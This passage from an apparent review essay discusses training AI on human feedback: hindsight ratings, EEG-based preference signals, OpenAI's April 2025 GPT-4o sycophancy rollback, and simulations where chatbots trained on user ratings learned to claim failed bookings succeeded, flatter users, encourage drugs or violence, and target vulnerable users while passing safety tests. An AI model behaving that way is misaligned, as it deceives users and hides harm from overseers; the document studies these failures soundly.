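Silver and Sutton also describe how a user could direct such a system. She might say "improve my fitness", and a neural network would turn her heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward. From time to time she would say how satisfied she was, and her answers would adjust how the network combined the measurements. A little human feedback could then guide a large amount of automatic learning. If the network rewarded exhausting exercise, her complaints should correct it, although Silver and Sutton say perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

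The proposal is a research programme, and its best evidence comes from games and mathematics. AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks them. No comparable program can check whether a poster is good. Ticket sales also depend on the band and the weather, and a garish poster might sell more tickets than a beautiful one. Silver and Sutton list "likes" as a possible signal, but likes measure attention as well as merit, as citations do. Only people can report what a poster is like to live with, so for taste, grounding a reward mostly means asking people for their verdict after they have lived with the work.

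Outcomes look more promising for acceptability, since a bad joke can silence a room. But participants in the study by Rai and colleagues expected that strangers would usually do nothing about a breach. If they are right, many breaches may have no visible outcome, and a system that learned only from visible reactions could conclude that strangers don't mind.

### Asking again once the outcome is known

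Someone who rates advice as soon as she gets it has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences her prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this gives a chatbot a reason to make people too optimistic. In simplified form, they compare two values:

Immediate value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

Hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, and U(s) is how well things would go for the user in that state. b(s) is the probability the user gives to s after talking to the chatbot. w(s) is the probability of s from a separate simulation that is not given the chatbot's answer.

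Suppose buying a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has the resolution she needs and −1 if it doesn't. A persuasive chatbot makes her 90% sure that it does, so she expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the real chance is 20%, the true expected value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The chatbot can raise her estimate by sounding more certain, but it can raise the true value only by helping her buy something else.

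Making people live with the results of bad advice would be slow and unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated the results. In their main test, a chatbot could see the features of three products and a customer could not. A larger language model played the customer, worked out what happened after the purchase, and chose the better of two conversations. When the larger model chose before learning the outcome, training the chatbot on those choices raised customers' satisfaction but pushed the real value of their purchases below zero. In one example, the chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. A version trained on choices made after learning the outcome told the customer the truth.

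The researchers then tested the finished chatbots with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement and could return it, after which everyone rated the service again.

| What the chatbot learned from | First rating | Rating with hindsight | Real value | Regret |
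|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback with simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The real value is −1 for an unsuitable item, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable item at the lowest price. The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The honest chatbot's ratings hardly changed the second time, which suggests that learning the outcome, and not just being asked twice, lowered the other chatbot's ratings.

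This is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward false claims. It is weaker evidence about taste, because the participants had learned a single fact about a requirement that somebody else had given them. The owner of a poster may change her mind about it for other reasons, such as noticing a clumsy detail, tiring of a trick that charmed her at first, or seeing how her guests react. To simulate these changes, a model would have to predict how she will feel after six months with the poster, and lived experience was supposed to supply that kind of knowledge.

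A later verdict isn't always better either. People get used to ugly things and defend choices they have paid for. Some of the change between verdicts is also chance, like the shifts Abe and colleagues found when people rated the same photographs twice. An experiment on delayed verdicts about taste would therefore need a second group who rated the poster again later without living with it.

### What brain signals can distinguish

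Asking people for verdicts interrupts them, and some cannot answer. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, is another source of feedback. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) hope EEG could help people whose illness prevents them from speaking or typing.

Researchers recorded the brain activity of ten healthy young adults as each looked at 130 AI-generated images and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. Using two seconds of activity ending shortly before the button press, the best of seven programs predicted the answer correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell most, to 75.9%, when the researchers left out the electrodes over the front of the head, and least when they left out those over the areas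 that control movement. This makes it less likely that the program was just detecting a finger about to move.

The figure would probably be lower in everyday use. Participants judged every image twice, and the researchers discarded the images on which a person's two answers differed. This excluded cases where people were unsure, which are common in matters of taste.

Zhang and colleagues then used the program to steer image generators. If it detected dissatisfaction, a language model criticised the image and rewrote the request for another attempt. The share of images that satisfied people rose from 65% to 92% for GPT-4o's image generator and from 3% to 28% for the older Stable Diffusion XL. But these gains were measured against each generator's first attempt. Several attempts without any brain signal might have done just as well, particularly since the signal didn't show what was wrong with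 the image.

The signal had only two values, satisfied and unsatisfied. When the request was for seven ice cubes and three coins, the program would treat a viewer's reaction the same way whether she was unsatisfied because there were six ice cubes or because the picture was ugly. The program had also learned to predict which button people would press, so the study gives no evidence that EEG reveals anything about the taste of people who can press a button that the button doesn't.

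Judging from brain activity what a person finds acceptable is harder still during conversation. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study with four men. Two of them watched a cursor jump towards or away from a target while a program learned to tell from their brain activity whether a jump was acceptable. It was right 67% of the time for one man and 64% for the other. The researchers then used the program while an AI system read out sentences with expected or odd endings, such as a soup that tasted of mould. Its output went up and down throughout, with no clear response to the important words, so they did not analyse it further. Another program, which estimated mental effort in the other two men, did somewhat better. Its estimates rose as an AI-run spelling contest got harder, though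 the rise was statistically significant for only one man.

The researchers suggest that a cursor going the wrong way may not produce the same response as an unexpected word. The difference matters for taste because a good punchline is unexpected, and a system that treated every surprise as an error would learn to avoid good jokes.

Robots are an easier case, because dropping a can is plainly a mistake. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used error-related potentials, brain responses that occur when a person notices an error. A program estimated the probability that a recording contained such a response, mostly with 70% to 90% accuracy, and the robot's reward fell as that probability rose. Late in training with this reward, a simulated arm succeeded in moving a can past obstacles 39% of the time, compared with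 54% when the researchers designed a detailed reward by hand and 0% when the arm was rewarded only for success and penalized for collisions.

The recordings came from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment. Nobody watched the simulated arm, so something other than a human observer must have matched the recordings to its movements. Kim and colleagues therefore showed that a robot can learn from an error signal that is often wrong. They had hoped to capture people's unspoken preferences, such as keeping a comfortable distance from a bottle, but these recordings could not reflect anyone's opinion of how close this arm came.

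### How approval rewards flattery

Feedback from everyday use has a serious weakness: people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. If a designer shows a chatbot her poster and it calls the poster wonderful, she may well press thumbs-up. Training on her approval makes the model more likely to give praise but teaches it nothing about posters. AI researchers call a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users sycophancy.

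Sycophancy became a public problem in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

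The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and its use of recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It calls this an early assessment and does not describe retraining the model without the ratings, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

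Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to trust the users' ratings. It later called this the wrong decision.

The testers had noticed a problem they could not fully describe and none of the company's measurements had detected, as we would expect if some of their knowledge was tacit. But this is a single case, which OpenAI recounted after the testers turned out to be right. To judge how far to trust such feelings, we would also need to know how often testers felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble.

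### Training against users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had reported more extreme versions of the same problem in simulations. The researchers started with a safety-trained version of Llama-3-8B and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

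In one simulation, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to react badly when told about it. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea. In other simulations, it learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

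The researchers also simulated a therapy service in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company that watched only its overall approval rate would find this very hard to see, because if all of that 2% switched from thumbs-down to thumbs-up, the rate would rise by two percentage points and look like a small improvement.

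Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The study therefore shows what training will do if such people exist and the chatbot can recognise them, but not how many real people would respond this way or how easily a chatbot could tell who they are. The personas that Jin and colleagues use to tailor answers could supply similar hints. OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

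### Remedies and the evidence for them

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it reported no results. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues is the best evidence that delaying feedback helps, and the benefit extended somewhat beyond shopping. On a separate set of tests, the average score for avoiding false statements was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. A measure of sycophancy improved much less, from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better). Delay works only if the person eventually finds out what went wrong, and someone who never shows her poster to anyone else may stay pleased with the flattery for years.

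Developers can also keep bad examples out of the training data. Jin and colleagues found that filtering made a large difference, but they measured how much people or models liked the answers, and flattering answers might do well on that measure. Williams and colleagues had language models remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly. This helped in some simulations, but in others the chatbot learned subtler ways to manipulate people. They also mixed ordinary safety training into each round, which reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. The chatbots still did better on safety tests, so a developer could have thought the problem was solved.

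The same finding limits another of OpenAI's remedies, testing every update for sycophancy before release. Such a test would presumably have caught the April 2025 update, whose flattery users noticed within days. But many of the manipulative chatbots in the simulations scored no worse than the original model on existing tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A test with a fixed set of questions is likely to miss a chatbot that misbehaves with only a few users.

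OpenAI also promised to let its testers' judgements block a release even when the measurements look good. The April episode supports this policy, though one success doesn't establish how reliable the testers are. The policy also brings back the problem of choosing judges. OpenAI's testers have absorbed its written principles for how a model should behave, so their unease shows that a model departs from the company's idea of good behaviour, which users might reasonably not share.

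A simpler precaution would be to separate people's judgements of things from their reactions to being judged. A designer has little reason to favour flattery when she chooses between two strangers' posters, but she does when she reacts to a verdict on her own. Developers could use the first kind of feedback to teach taste and the second as evidence of the model's tact. None of these studies tested this separation.

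### Consent and the people left out

A paid annotator knows that her verdicts will train a model, but the woman with the wedding toast was just trying to avoid an awkward evening. Her message also contains information about her sister, the ex-boyfriend and his parents, none of whom agreed to its use. A persona adds to the privacy problem because it combines remarks she made on different days for different reasons. Jin and colleagues list privacy-preserving personalisation as future work. The health assistant that Silver and Sutton describe would follow a person's sleep, activity and diet for months, which would reveal far more about them than a rating does.

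Brain signals such as error-related potentials are involuntary, so people can't withhold them as they can a press of a thumbs-down button. A guest who smiles politely at a host's joke might not want a headset to record that she found it offensive. Zhang and colleagues call for informed consent, encryption and safeguards against decoding people's private states without permission. Consent is fairly simple for a 90-minute laboratory session, but meaningful consent would be harder for a device worn all day, because the wearer can't know in advance what she will react to.

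Everyday feedback also comes from an uneven selection of people. When Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% wanted a serious, formal tone and only 4.9% a casual or funny one. This may reflect who was using ChatGPT, and for what, more than how people like to talk. For training, the researchers kept only users with enough conversations and meaningful feedback, which left out anyone who gave up after one bad answer. Variety among users matters, since a model trained on the conversations of 1,268 people did better than one trained on a similar amount of data from ten.

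More users would not necessarily fill the gaps in what models know about norms. Models' estimates of everyday norms tended to be worse for less developed societies, where fewer people may use chatbots and complain to them in detail. The EEG studies drew on far narrower groups, and Zhang and colleagues did not recruit the people they most want to help.

Telling users that their reactions train a model would partly answer the objection about consent, but it would also change how they react. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback once they know a model learns from it. Some will presumably give it strategically, as Williams and colleagues warn, rewarding the behaviour they want the model to show everyone else.
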